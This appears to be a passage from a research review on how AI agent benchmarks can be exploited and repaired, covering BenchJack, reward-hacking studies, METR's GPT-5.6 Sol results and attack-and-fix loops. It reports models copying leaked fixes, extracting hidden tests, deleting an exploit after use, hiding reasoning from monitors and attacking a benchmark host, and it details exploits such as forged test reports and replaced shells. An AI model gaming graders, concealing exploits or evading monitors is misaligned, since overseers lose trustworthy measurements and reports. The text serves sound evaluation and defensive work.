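Wang and colleagues state that they used the full scope for all their published figures, so sampling isn't an objection to those figures. It does matter for anyone who uses BenchJack on a new benchmark. If an exploit passes all of 10 randomly chosen tasks, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 26% of the benchmark:

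1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

With five tasks, the limit is 45%. Choosing tasks from each type is better than choosing at random when the types have separate graders. On AgentBench, a sample of database tasks alone would have given a hack rate of 100% instead of 33%. An auditor who has run only a sample should report the number of tasks tested and explain from the code why the exploit should work on the others.

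### Which results hold up

Near-total hack rates are most credible for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SkillsBench, NetArena and Terminal-Bench (whichever version was tested). In each case, the agent only had to submit an answer or run commands through its normal tools. The rate for AgentBench's 300 database tasks is also credible. FrontierSWE belongs in this group if the exploit works with the real containers.

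The claim that nine of the ten benchmarks have hack rates close to 100% is less well supported, because WebArena and MLE-bench don't meet the rules and OSWorld's last few dozen tasks need clearer evidence. The claim that all ten gave credit for work that wasn't done still holds despite these objections.

### Evidence from other teams

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of the ten exploits. The closest comparison is an audit of 1,860 tasks from five terminal-agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes its method. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were told to pass each task without solving it, and they couldn't see the grading code.

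*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which 409 tasks (22%) were hackable. Of the 4,848 runs that passed, an LLM judge classified 75% as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a suspected hack and found no false positives.

Other papers count the same 3,632 hacking runs differently. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) began with 395 candidate tasks and kept 331 after a more thorough round of attacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) counts 323 tasks. Depending on the count, 17% to 22% of tasks are hackable.

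These rates are far below BenchJack's 100% for Terminal-Bench, but the figures aren't directly comparable. BenchJack read the grading code and looked for one exploit that worked on every task, while the other attackers had to find an exploit for each task without seeing how it would be graded. *Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports that attackers with access to the grading code find exploits that attackers without it miss. The lower rates also include tasks from four other benchmarks.

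Most independent evidence on SWE-bench Pro concerns a different flaw, the later commits left in the project's history. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) documents a run in which GPT-5.6 searched the full history, found the commit with the solution and displayed the finished file. Adams and colleagues became suspicious when a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend without a similar gain on other benchmarks. Both cases confirm that an agent could get undeserved credit on SWE-bench Pro, but neither tests BenchJack's exploit.

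The maintainers of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench don't appear to have replied publicly to the paper. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had already begun their own repairs. They announced fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) describes the audit that led to these fixes, which covered faulty instructions, verifiers and environments. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points on the corrected version, so some of the faults had been causing legitimate attempts to fail.

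That 31% defect rate is consistent with a hack rate of 100%, because a task with clear instructions and accurate tests can still run those tests with a program that the agent has replaced. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses the corrected version for its experiments on the grounds that it contains fewer unknown reward hacks. Correcting individual tasks would not by itself stop an agent from exploiting the tools that the tests share.

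OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, has stopped using it for reasons that have little to do with BenchJack's exploit. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks, which is evidence of contamination.

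## Whether models use these flaws, and what published scores are worth

The exploits BenchJack built show how much undeserved credit a script can get. The scores people quote come from models, and whether those scores are too high depends on what the models did during their runs and how well they would have done without the flaws.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

People often treat proof that a benchmark can be exploited as proof that its published scores are inflated. Between the two is a separate claim, that a model did exploit it, and each claim needs its own evidence:

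| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark can be exploited | An exploit that works in an ordinary run | One patch passed all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| A model exploited it | A record of a run in which the model used the flaw and got credit because of it | IQuest-Coder-V1 copied fixes from later commits |
| The score is inflated by a known amount | A rerun of the same system with only the flaw removed | Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro |

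Let *u* be the share of all tasks that a model passed by using a flaw, and *r* the share of those tasks that it would have solved anyway. Then

inflation = *u*(1 − *r*)

A hack rate is only an upper bound on *u* for the exploit that produced it. Reading the traces gives an estimate of *u* but not *r*, because a model that copied a fix might have been able to write one itself. A rerun measures the whole product, although some results will also change by chance.

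Even the second claim can be hard to establish. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* calls a pass "unearned" if the agent got credit without meeting the requirements, and counts it as reward hacking only if the record shows that an illegitimate method produced the credit. In one run, the agent downloaded the project's own version of the test file it was supposed to write, which is reward hacking. In another, the agent put its tests in the wrong file and passed anyway, which is unearned but not reward hacking. Counting every unearned pass as reward hacking would therefore exaggerate how often models cheat, although every unearned pass makes the score too high.

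### IQuest-Coder-V1's corrected score

IQuest-Coder-V1's claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified is 407 of the 500 tasks. According to a discussion on Hacker News, its developer, IQuestLab, had published the model's traces, and outsiders discovered that the model was looking up future commits. One commenter thought IQuestLab would have caught the problem immediately by looking at a single output.

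IQuestLab had used outdated container images. It reran the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, or 381 tasks, according to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a third-party review by AiCybr. The corrected score is also IQuestLab's own measurement.

Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly a quarter of the correct answers, or about 102 tasks, were copied fixes. If the model had failed all of those without copying, its score would have been about 61%. It lost only 26 tasks, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the copied ones unaided (*r* ≈ 74%). Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, with *u* at about 55% and a drop of 14.1 points, also has an *r* of about 74% by the same calculation. The match is probably a coincidence, since both values of *u* are rough and the Opus rerun also blocked legitimate uses of the internet. In both cases, the share of copied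 answers was about four times the inflation in the score.

Some researchers skip the rerun and give copied or leaked answers no credit, which amounts to setting *r* to zero. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) does this for contamination and compares four models' average scores over 20 benchmark entries. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average before the deduction (85.17) and the lowest after it (68.55). On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its score fell from 100 to 3.66. A model this capable can almost certainly solve more than 3.66% of short programming problems, so the adjusted score is only a lower bound on its ability.

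The new ranking depends on the same assumption. If each of the four models could have answered 74% of its leaked questions unaided, ERNIE would average about 80.9 and still rank first.

### How often models exploit benchmarks

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 and other models were reward hacking in its tests. Wang and colleagues cite METR as finding reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate depends heavily on the task, although the figure is often quoted as if it described the models in general.

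*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints a table from the METR report with much higher rates. The model hacked in 80% of attempts, both under the original prompt and when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The rate fell to 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and rose to 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The table has no run counts. Every rate is a multiple of five, so each could come from as few as 20 runs, in which case the difference between 80% and 70% would be two runs.

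These results come from older models, but newer models vary just as much between tasks. Rogero cites a METR finding from early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. On BrowseComp, Anthropic documented 18 attempts by the same model to recover the answer key, two of which succeeded. When Jain cut off access to leaked fixes on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point on each.

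Other models lost much more. Jain's results for SWE-bench Multilingual cover 18 combinations of a model and an effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into each task. Five of them are:

| Model (effort) | Standard score | Restricted score | Drop in points | Rank, standard to restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 1 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 | 3 to 3 |
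| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9 to 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 | 10 to 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | 15 to 8 |

The results Cursor published moved its own model, Composer 2.5, from the middle of the table to the bottom, which makes the comparison easier to believe. However, Cursor also sells access to coding models and promotes its own private benchmark as the alternative. The size of the drop also depends on how the model runs. Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at max effort, and Jain found more hacking attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

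*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), from three Chinese research institutions, found an even larger effect in its own repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, where one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 percentage points once the leaks were closed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), from the same work, reports that 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Blocking leaks shouldn't help a model, so the 15 are probably mostly chance, and a similar number of the 186 may be too. The net loss of 171 tasks is therefore a better measure of the leaks' effect than the 186. On 731 tasks, that would be 23.4 points rather than 21.48, so the two figures may describe different models or different stages of the repair.

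Weak tests can also inflate scores without any cheating. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that 28.5% of a sample of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that an incorrect patch could pass. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models scored 14.14 percentage points higher on these tasks than on tasks with stronger tests that humans had rated equally difficult. If the sample is typical and the whole difference is undeserved credit, weak tests add about four points to the average score (0.285 × 14.14). The true figure could be lower, because tasks with weak tests may be easier in ways that the difficulty ratings don't capture.

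In most of these documented cases, models found an answer or details of the hidden tests rather than tampering with the grader. None of the runs described here passed SWE-bench by forging its test report, the method behind BenchJack's 100% hack rate. But models do sometimes interfere with grading on other benchmarks. Shetty and Jain (2025) report that frontier models exploited the evaluation infrastructure of GSO, a benchmark in which agents have to make code run faster.

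A model can also leave the benchmark's environment. According to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the benchmark host Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

Rogero compares three conflicting sets of results on this question. In Jain's results, newer models generally gained more from leaks, but GPT models didn't follow this pattern. ImpossibleBench, a test suite that measures how readily models exploit test cases, found that more capable models cheated more, except among Claude models. SpecBench, which covers long coding tasks, found that more capable models did less reward hacking overall.

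Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Rogero cites a third purpose-built suite, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, in which models that didn't hack the standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. A strong model may not need to cheat on a task that a weaker one finds hard. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, they mostly cheat on tasks they would otherwise have failed, so *r* is low and each exploit adds more to the score.

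A test suite built to measure cheating can do so more cleanly than a public benchmark, because its designers can arrange the tasks so that any pass, or any use of a planted shortcut, is clear evidence of cheating. But the rates it finds can't be applied to published scores on ordinary benchmarks, because a model that takes an easy shortcut in the suite may never find a harder one there.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

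METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model METR tested used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, but did not publish the rate.

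The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implicit assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done these tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done about as well as on similar tasks |
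| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | It could have done all of them honestly |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. Each confidence interval is calculated for only one way of treating the attempts, so it doesn't account for this difference. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. An estimate of 270 hours, or more than 30 eight-hour working days, is far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

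METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those benchmarks could also have exploitable flaws, so they are a weaker check than they seem. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

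The 11.3-hour figure comes from METR's usual method, so it is the most comparable with earlier models' results. It probably understates what the model can do, since the model may have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on. METR could narrow the range by fixing the flaws and rerunning those tasks.

### What inspecting traces can miss

People found many of these cases by reading the traces, which is a good argument for publishing them. But a trace may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues mention that Anthropic documented a model, Mythos Preview, deleting its exploit after running it. Someone who inspected only the files left at the end would miss this. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend recording tool use and file access from outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't alter the record.

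They also suggest canaries, which are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If an agent repeats one, it has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, but canaries can miss cheating because an agent could use a place without one or read the value without repeating it.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but inspectors can't rely on it. According to Rogero, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A monitor that looked only for stated intentions would miss the other 28%. Rogero also cites research in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning during training learned to hide it and kept hacking. METR therefore regards OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning as good practice. It would worry if a future model seemed much better behaved, because the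 model might have learned to evade detection.

Reading thousands of traces takes too long for people, so evaluators often use another model, and its mistakes can distort the rate. If *π* is the true share of runs with an exploit, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

Suppose a model cheated in 2% of 500 passing runs, and the detector catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 3% of honest runs. It will flag about 8 real exploits and 15 honest runs, so the reported rate will be more than twice the true one. When cheating is common, the reported rate can instead be too low. If the same detector flagged 63% of runs, the true share would be about 78%. Jain hid the test results from the auditor that produced the 63% figure for Opus 4.8, so that a pass or failure couldn't influence its verdict,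 but doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong.

Shetty and Jain's detector for GSO examines the finished patch instead. When a patch passes the tests, GPT-5 compares it with an expert's patch several times, using written criteria for what counts as a real improvement, and the detector takes the majority verdict. It can catch a patch that removes a feature to save time, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning, but it can't catch a copied fix, because a correct patch looks the same whether the model wrote it or copied it.

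Neither kind of inspection can show that an answer came from training data if the model simply writes it down, and neither helps a reader who has only the score.

### Whether exploitable benchmarks make scores meaningless

Wang and colleagues argue that a high score on an exploitable benchmark mixes real problem-solving with exploitation, and that people who rely on the score have no principled way to separate the two. They also object to relying on inspection because it is costly, its detectors are unreliable, and it can catch cheating only after it has happened.

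A benchmark's scores can be meaningful even if a model could exploit its flaws. The usual argument is that evaluators can inspect most runs and that most models try to do the task. Opus 4.6's results on the two SWE-bench variants support this. Both benchmarks had leaks that a model could exploit, yet the leaks distorted Opus 4.6's standard scores by at most a point.

But the reply has become weaker for newer models. Opus 4.8 retrieved a fix in most of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs, so nobody can assume that a model with access to the answers will ignore them. Its restricted score was still 73.0%, so the standard score, though misleading about the model's level, contained a lot of information about its ability.

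Known leaks also can't account for all of the progress over time. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months. If the earliest model had gained nothing from leaks and the latest had gained 21.48 points, the largest published drop, about 35.5 of the 57 points would remain. Some of that remainder could come from contamination or undiscovered leaks.

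Small differences between models are much less reliable, because leaks raise some scores more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the increase ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 points. Composer 2.5 was 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 at max effort in the standard harness but 4.5 points behind it in the restricted one. A lead of a few points on an unrestricted benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better at programming.

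How much a score can be trusted depends on how the evaluator ran the benchmark. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and removes all repository history after the date of each issue, so a model can't look up the fix in either place. Those restrictions wouldn't stop a patch from forging the test report, but that exploit is easier to rule out afterwards because the configuration file it needs has to be in the submitted patch, where anyone with the patches can search for it.

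## Repairing a benchmark

A developer can repair a benchmark with a patch or a redesign. A patch changes the benchmark's code to block a known exploit but leaves the agent with the same access as before. For example, deleting old reward files before FrontierSWE's grading script runs is a patch, because the agent can still alter the programs that write the new file. A redesign, such as grading in a separate container, stops the evaluator from relying on things the agent can change.

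Patches take less work, so it matters how often they are enough.

### One round of patches

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent try to repair the ten benchmarks they had audited. For each one, the agent received the working exploit and BenchJack's list of flaws, then changed the benchmark's code to fix the flaws and block the exploit. When the researchers reran the original exploit, its hack rate fell to nearly zero on almost every benchmark. BenchJack then audited the patched versions and tried to build new exploits. This time the hack rate was less than half its original level on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena.

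| Benchmark | Tasks passed before | Tasks passed after | Mistaken assumption in the patched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) | The grader can find a Python interpreter that the agent hasn't touched |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (98.7%) | The agent cannot match the test rows to public data |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (94.6%) | The shell that runs the tests is genuine |
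| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 (89.8%) | Fake test tools are small files |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80.0%) | Only files with certain names can load code into the test run |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69.3%) | The agent's code can alter only the evaluator's own functions |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23.4%) | Harmful configuration files are in the project's top folder |
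| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15.0%) | Programs in the agent's container are genuine when the checks run |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (7.9%) | An agent that has taken three actions has investigated the task |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6.4%) | An answer that contains the right word is right |

A developer who had only rerun the old exploits would have concluded that nearly all the patches worked. The starting figures for WebArena and OSWorld are probably too high, but even measured from the more conservative figures of 335 and 330 tasks, both hack rates fell by far more than half.

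### How the new exploits got through

SWE-bench Verified's patched harness rejects any submission that adds or changes a configuration file on a forbidden list. The new exploit puts its code in an ordinary project file and adds a line elsewhere in the project to load it. Pytest has to import the project to test it, so the exploit's code runs, prints passing results and ends the process before the real tests start. A longer list of forbidden files wouldn't solve this, because the tests can't run without the project's own code. Most of the 100 tasks that the exploit missed come from Django, where it failed more because it often got the format of the test names wrong than because of the patch.

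The patched Terminal-Bench harness printed a secret random marker before and after the test output, and the parser ignored everything outside the markers. But the agent had administrator rights and could replace the shell, the program that runs the test script. The harness itself printed the markers before and after running the fake shell, so the agent got false results between them without knowing the secret.

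SkillsBench's patches delete suspicious test tools only if they are below a certain size, to avoid deleting genuine files. The new exploit padded its fake tools with comments until they exceeded that size.

FrontierSWE's patches remove false rewards and search the container for a genuine Python interpreter. Many grading scripts stopped before they reached these checks, perhaps partly because of the substitute container images. Where the checks ran, the search accepted a backup copy the agent had set up.

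NetArena's patched evaluator restores its own checking functions after running the agent's code, but not the graph library that the new exploit altered. AgentBench's patches moved the reference solution for its operating-system tasks into a clean container, but the checks that follow it still run in the agent's container.

Most of the patches that kept working removed a capability altogether. In AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena, safe parsers or fixed lists of functions replaced code execution. MLE-bench's private labels are no longer in the agent's container. SWE-bench Verified used to skip grading if it found a saved report. The patched version accepts a saved report only if it has a fingerprint calculated from the submission, the task and the container image, and no later exploit bypassed this check.

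SWE-bench Pro received the strongest patches, which made the workspace read-only, blocked network access, moved the parser to the host and rejected any run in which a required test also appeared as a failure. The new exploit still passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%), because the harness removed configuration files from the top folder but not from the folders below it. It passed none of the 465 tasks in other programming languages.

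Wang and colleagues conclude that patches work when the data the grader reads comes from a different account, process or container than the agent's. This explains the failures on Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench well but fits some other results less neatly. They count MLE-bench among the benchmarks with this separation, yet 74 of its 75 tasks could still be exploited because the labels were public. They also list OSWorld and AgentBench both among the benchmarks where separation made patches work and among those that patches cannot defend. Separation looks necessary for many repairs, but it doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere.

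### Repeated attacks and the word "unhackable"

One round of patches exposes the next weakness, so Wang and colleagues also ran the process as a loop. In each round, BenchJack attacks the latest version of the benchmark and the coding agent patches the flaws BenchJack finds. The loop ends when BenchJack can't build a working exploit or the remaining flaws need a redesign.

They ran three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The hack rate fell in every round and ended below 10% on all four, with OSWorld and WebArena at zero. They summarise this as a fall from near 100%, but AgentBench started at 33%. They chose these four because the first round had already worked on them, so the results don't show what three rounds would do for the other six.

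Wang and colleagues tested the final versions of WebArena and OSWorld with one auditor, BenchJack running on Claude Code, and it failed to find another exploit. They call these versions "unhackable", but a different auditor, or the same one with more time, might find an exploit.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* gives a good example of how misleading such a failure can be. Its loop uses three language-model agents:

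1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the grader to reject the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes.

If all three of the hacker's attempts fail, the loop declares the task robust against that hacker and stops. The researchers tried this on KernelBench, the benchmark of fast programs for graphics processors. They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired graders, both with hints from published exploits and without hints:

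| KernelBench grader | Hinted attacks that passed | Unhinted attacks that passed | Honest solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After a loop whose hacker couldn't read the grading code | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| After the full loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the full loop, with two defences relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The second grader passed the loop's own test after two rounds, but half of the hinted attacks on it still worked. Without hints, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of its attacks on the second grader, the same rate as on the original.

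In the full loop, the hacker could read the grading code, and the fixers could share their repairs between tasks. Reading the code made some attacks much easier to find. KernelBench calculates a speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. One hacker with access to the code slowed down the reference program and scored a speed-up of 93,862 times. No hacker used this trick in 49 attempts on the same task without the code.

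The loop can fail even when the grader is separated first. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* starts its attack-and-repair loop only after moving the grader to a separate container. Houlamy and colleagues report that the strongest attacker with access to the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on the Terminal-Bench tasks. They point out that this design still computes the verdict where the agent's code runs.

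Anyone who claims that a benchmark resists attack therefore needs to report which model attacked it, what the model could read and how many attempts it had.

### Patches that reject honest work

The full loop on KernelBench produced a grader with a hack rate of zero because it failed every submission. To save money, the researchers had used the benchmark's reference solution in place of the solver. The reference solution never calls the standard function for loading custom graphics code, which most honest solutions need, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits.

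In one round, a fixer noticed the problem and corrected it, which raised the pass rate for Gemini's honest solutions to 94%. The next rounds copied the faulty defence back from other tasks, and the rate returned to zero. Sharing repairs between tasks with the same grader saves work, but it also spreads mistakes.

Relaxing two defences solved the problem in the final version without letting attacks through. Earlier, after round five, relaxing them raised the success rate of unhinted attacks from 0% to 61%, so much of the apparent security at that stage came from rejecting everything.

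The loop on Terminal-Bench did include a language-model solver, and the damage was smaller. Across 77 tasks, the patches lowered the pass rate from 50% to 39% for hinted attacks and from 39% to 17% for unhinted ones. They also lowered the pass rate for honest attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%, about the same drop in percentage points as for hinted attacks.

Some of those honest attempts may have contained mistakes that the original tests missed, but others were probably correct. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with the reference solution's calculations. This stopped agents from faking a sign that training had finished, but it also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common technique for making such models more reliable.

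BenchJack's loop has no solver, and Wang and colleagues don't report how honest agents score on the patched benchmarks. At least three of their patches could lower those scores:

- MLE-bench's stricter gold threshold means that nobody can win gold in the competition where a perfect submission only ties it. Wang and colleagues list this among the patches that worked.
- OSWorld now gives zero on tasks whose expected value comes from the agent's virtual machine, whatever the agent does.
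- An OSWorld agent that recognises an impossible task from the first screenshot fails unless it takes three other actions before saying so.

Part of OSWorld's improvement may therefore come from tasks that have become impossible to pass. Running the reference solutions and a few honest agents after each patch would reveal most such problems.

Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. *Hacker-Fixer Loops* mentions a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside a container, the result looks the same as after an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can tell them apart.

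### What structural repairs cost

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish between inner protections, which are limits on behaviour that the agent learns in training, and outer protections, which are built into the environment. They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on the inner kind. For benchmarks of hacking skill, they want the environment to be more secure than the program under attack, because otherwise breaking the benchmark may be easier than doing the task.

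Harbor lets developers run the grader in its own container and install the test software there in advance, which removes the download that BenchJack's original Terminal-Bench exploit hijacked. However, the grader receives only copied files, so it can't inspect a program that was running in the agent's container, and the task's author has to list every file the grader needs. The feature is optional, so an existing task gets no protection until somebody edits it.

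The harness also has to copy files selectively. It must leave out altered test tools, but if it copies too little, an honest agent that saved its work in an unexpected place will fail.

SplitBench keeps answers outside the test environment. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 existing tasks to this format by having one AI agent rewrite each task's grading and another look for ways to break it. The median cost was about $10 a task, which suggests a total of around $1,800.

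A less demanding option is Harbor's Rewardkit Worker, proposed in October 2026, which runs the submitted code under a restricted account in the grader's container. Houlamy and colleagues note that the answers stay in that container, protected only by file permissions, and that each task's author decides whether to use the tool. A grader that relies on the submitted program's exit code can still pass a failed attempt.

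**Canaries.** Abdelnabi and colleagues want developers to put canaries (hidden random values) in every source that might help an agent cheat during a run, and to distrust the score of any agent that repeats one.

Canaries are easy to add, but they detect cheating without preventing it. They also miss an agent that reads a canary without repeating it. A decoy file with a false answer as its canary would catch more agents, because an agent that copied the answer would submit the canary. Developers would also have to check for false alarms, since an honest agent that searches a whole disk for a file name might print a canary by accident.

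**Attack budgets.** Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest spending a fixed amount, such as $10,000, on attacking a benchmark and treating it as effectively secure if the attacks fail, though they note that this isn't a guarantee. If an agent can do the tasks for less than that amount but can't cheat within it, its score is more likely to reflect ability.

The comparison works less well when all the tasks share a grader. Honest work costs money on every task, but an agent has to find a shared exploit only once, and later agents can reuse it. The same budget also tests some benchmarks more thoroughly than others. Spread evenly over SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, $10,000 is $20 a task, which may be enough to find a flaw in the shared harness but not many flaws in the tests for individual tasks. As models improve, the same money buys a stronger attack, so developers have to repeat the test.

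Test suites also need repeated revision. *TestJack* (2026) argues that strengthening a suite once, before seeing any submissions, catches only the mistakes its writers expected. It proposes auditing passing submissions and continuing to improve the evaluator in response. Maintainers would then have to regrade old submissions after each change to keep scores comparable.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* adds a final check. After fixing a flaw that let agents pass without doing the task, its researchers collect new attempts and judge them by the same standard as the old ones. This shows whether agents have found another way to do so, which rerunning the old attempts could not.

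### What maintainers have changed

Wang and colleagues describe the patches for their ten benchmarks as "merged or proposed" without reporting which the maintainers accepted. It isn't clear whether OSWorld's official version includes any of the patches proposed for it.

SWE-bench's developers already had code to hide later commits when the history leak was discovered, but the code missed some commits and they have since corrected it. Benchmark users made other repairs. Poolside found that all four agentic benchmarks it used for its Laguna models leaked solutions, through the project history or web searches. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company removed the history from the affected images, ran its own evaluations on the repaired versions and sent the fixes to the official repositories.

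These fixes can take a long time to arrive. Adams and colleagues say someone had reported the leak in SWE-bench Pro the year before they wrote about it. Removing the history also closes only the smaller of the two main routes Cursor found in its audit of Opus 4.8, because the model copied fixes from the web far more often than from the history.

SWE-bench's harness still grades each submission from a log that the submitted code can write to. The developers have therefore only partly patched the flaw that allows forged test reports, though they fixed the leak with something close to a redesign.

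Besides correcting individual tasks, Terminal-Bench's maintainers have an AI agent attack each task once during review, and people read the record of the attack. The maintainers have also begun to adopt the Rewardkit Worker. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* describes an earlier structural change, a newer task format that prevents authors from accidentally copying the tests into the agent's container image. The older format relied on each author to avoid this mistake.

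### AGENT4SCI: separation from the start

Zhong, Li and colleagues built the benchmark AGENT4SCI after their first design failed (*Automating ML for Science*, 2026). Its tasks involve improving published machine-learning models for scientific problems, such as forecasting carbon or finding dead trees in images. In a pilot, agents worked directly in the original research repositories and reported their own scores. They gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data, changing the metric or hard-coding the output. Zhong and colleagues don't assume the agents meant to cheat, since many repositories had no clear metric or fixed test set.

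The final version has 25 tasks and evaluates each run in three stages:

1. The agent works in its own container with training data and, where available, validation data. It submits code and trained models.
2. A separate evaluation agent runs the submission on a hidden test set in another container.
3. An auditing agent reads the record of the run and looks for cheating.

The auditors flagged no runs. This would be weak evidence on its own, but Zhong and colleagues also had three different agents audit half of the runs again, and those agents flagged none either. In the pilot, auditors from all three model families caught every known case of cheating.

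Separation alone may not explain the improvement, because Zhong and colleagues cleaned up the repositories at the same time. The submitted code still runs on the hidden test data, so malicious code might be able to interfere with its own evaluation.

Most of the work was manual. The team had to reproduce each published result before accepting a task, and two reviewers checked every environment. Three benchmarks lacked training code, which the team had to add, and two needed a new validation set. Only 10 of the 497 candidates from one conference met all the requirements.
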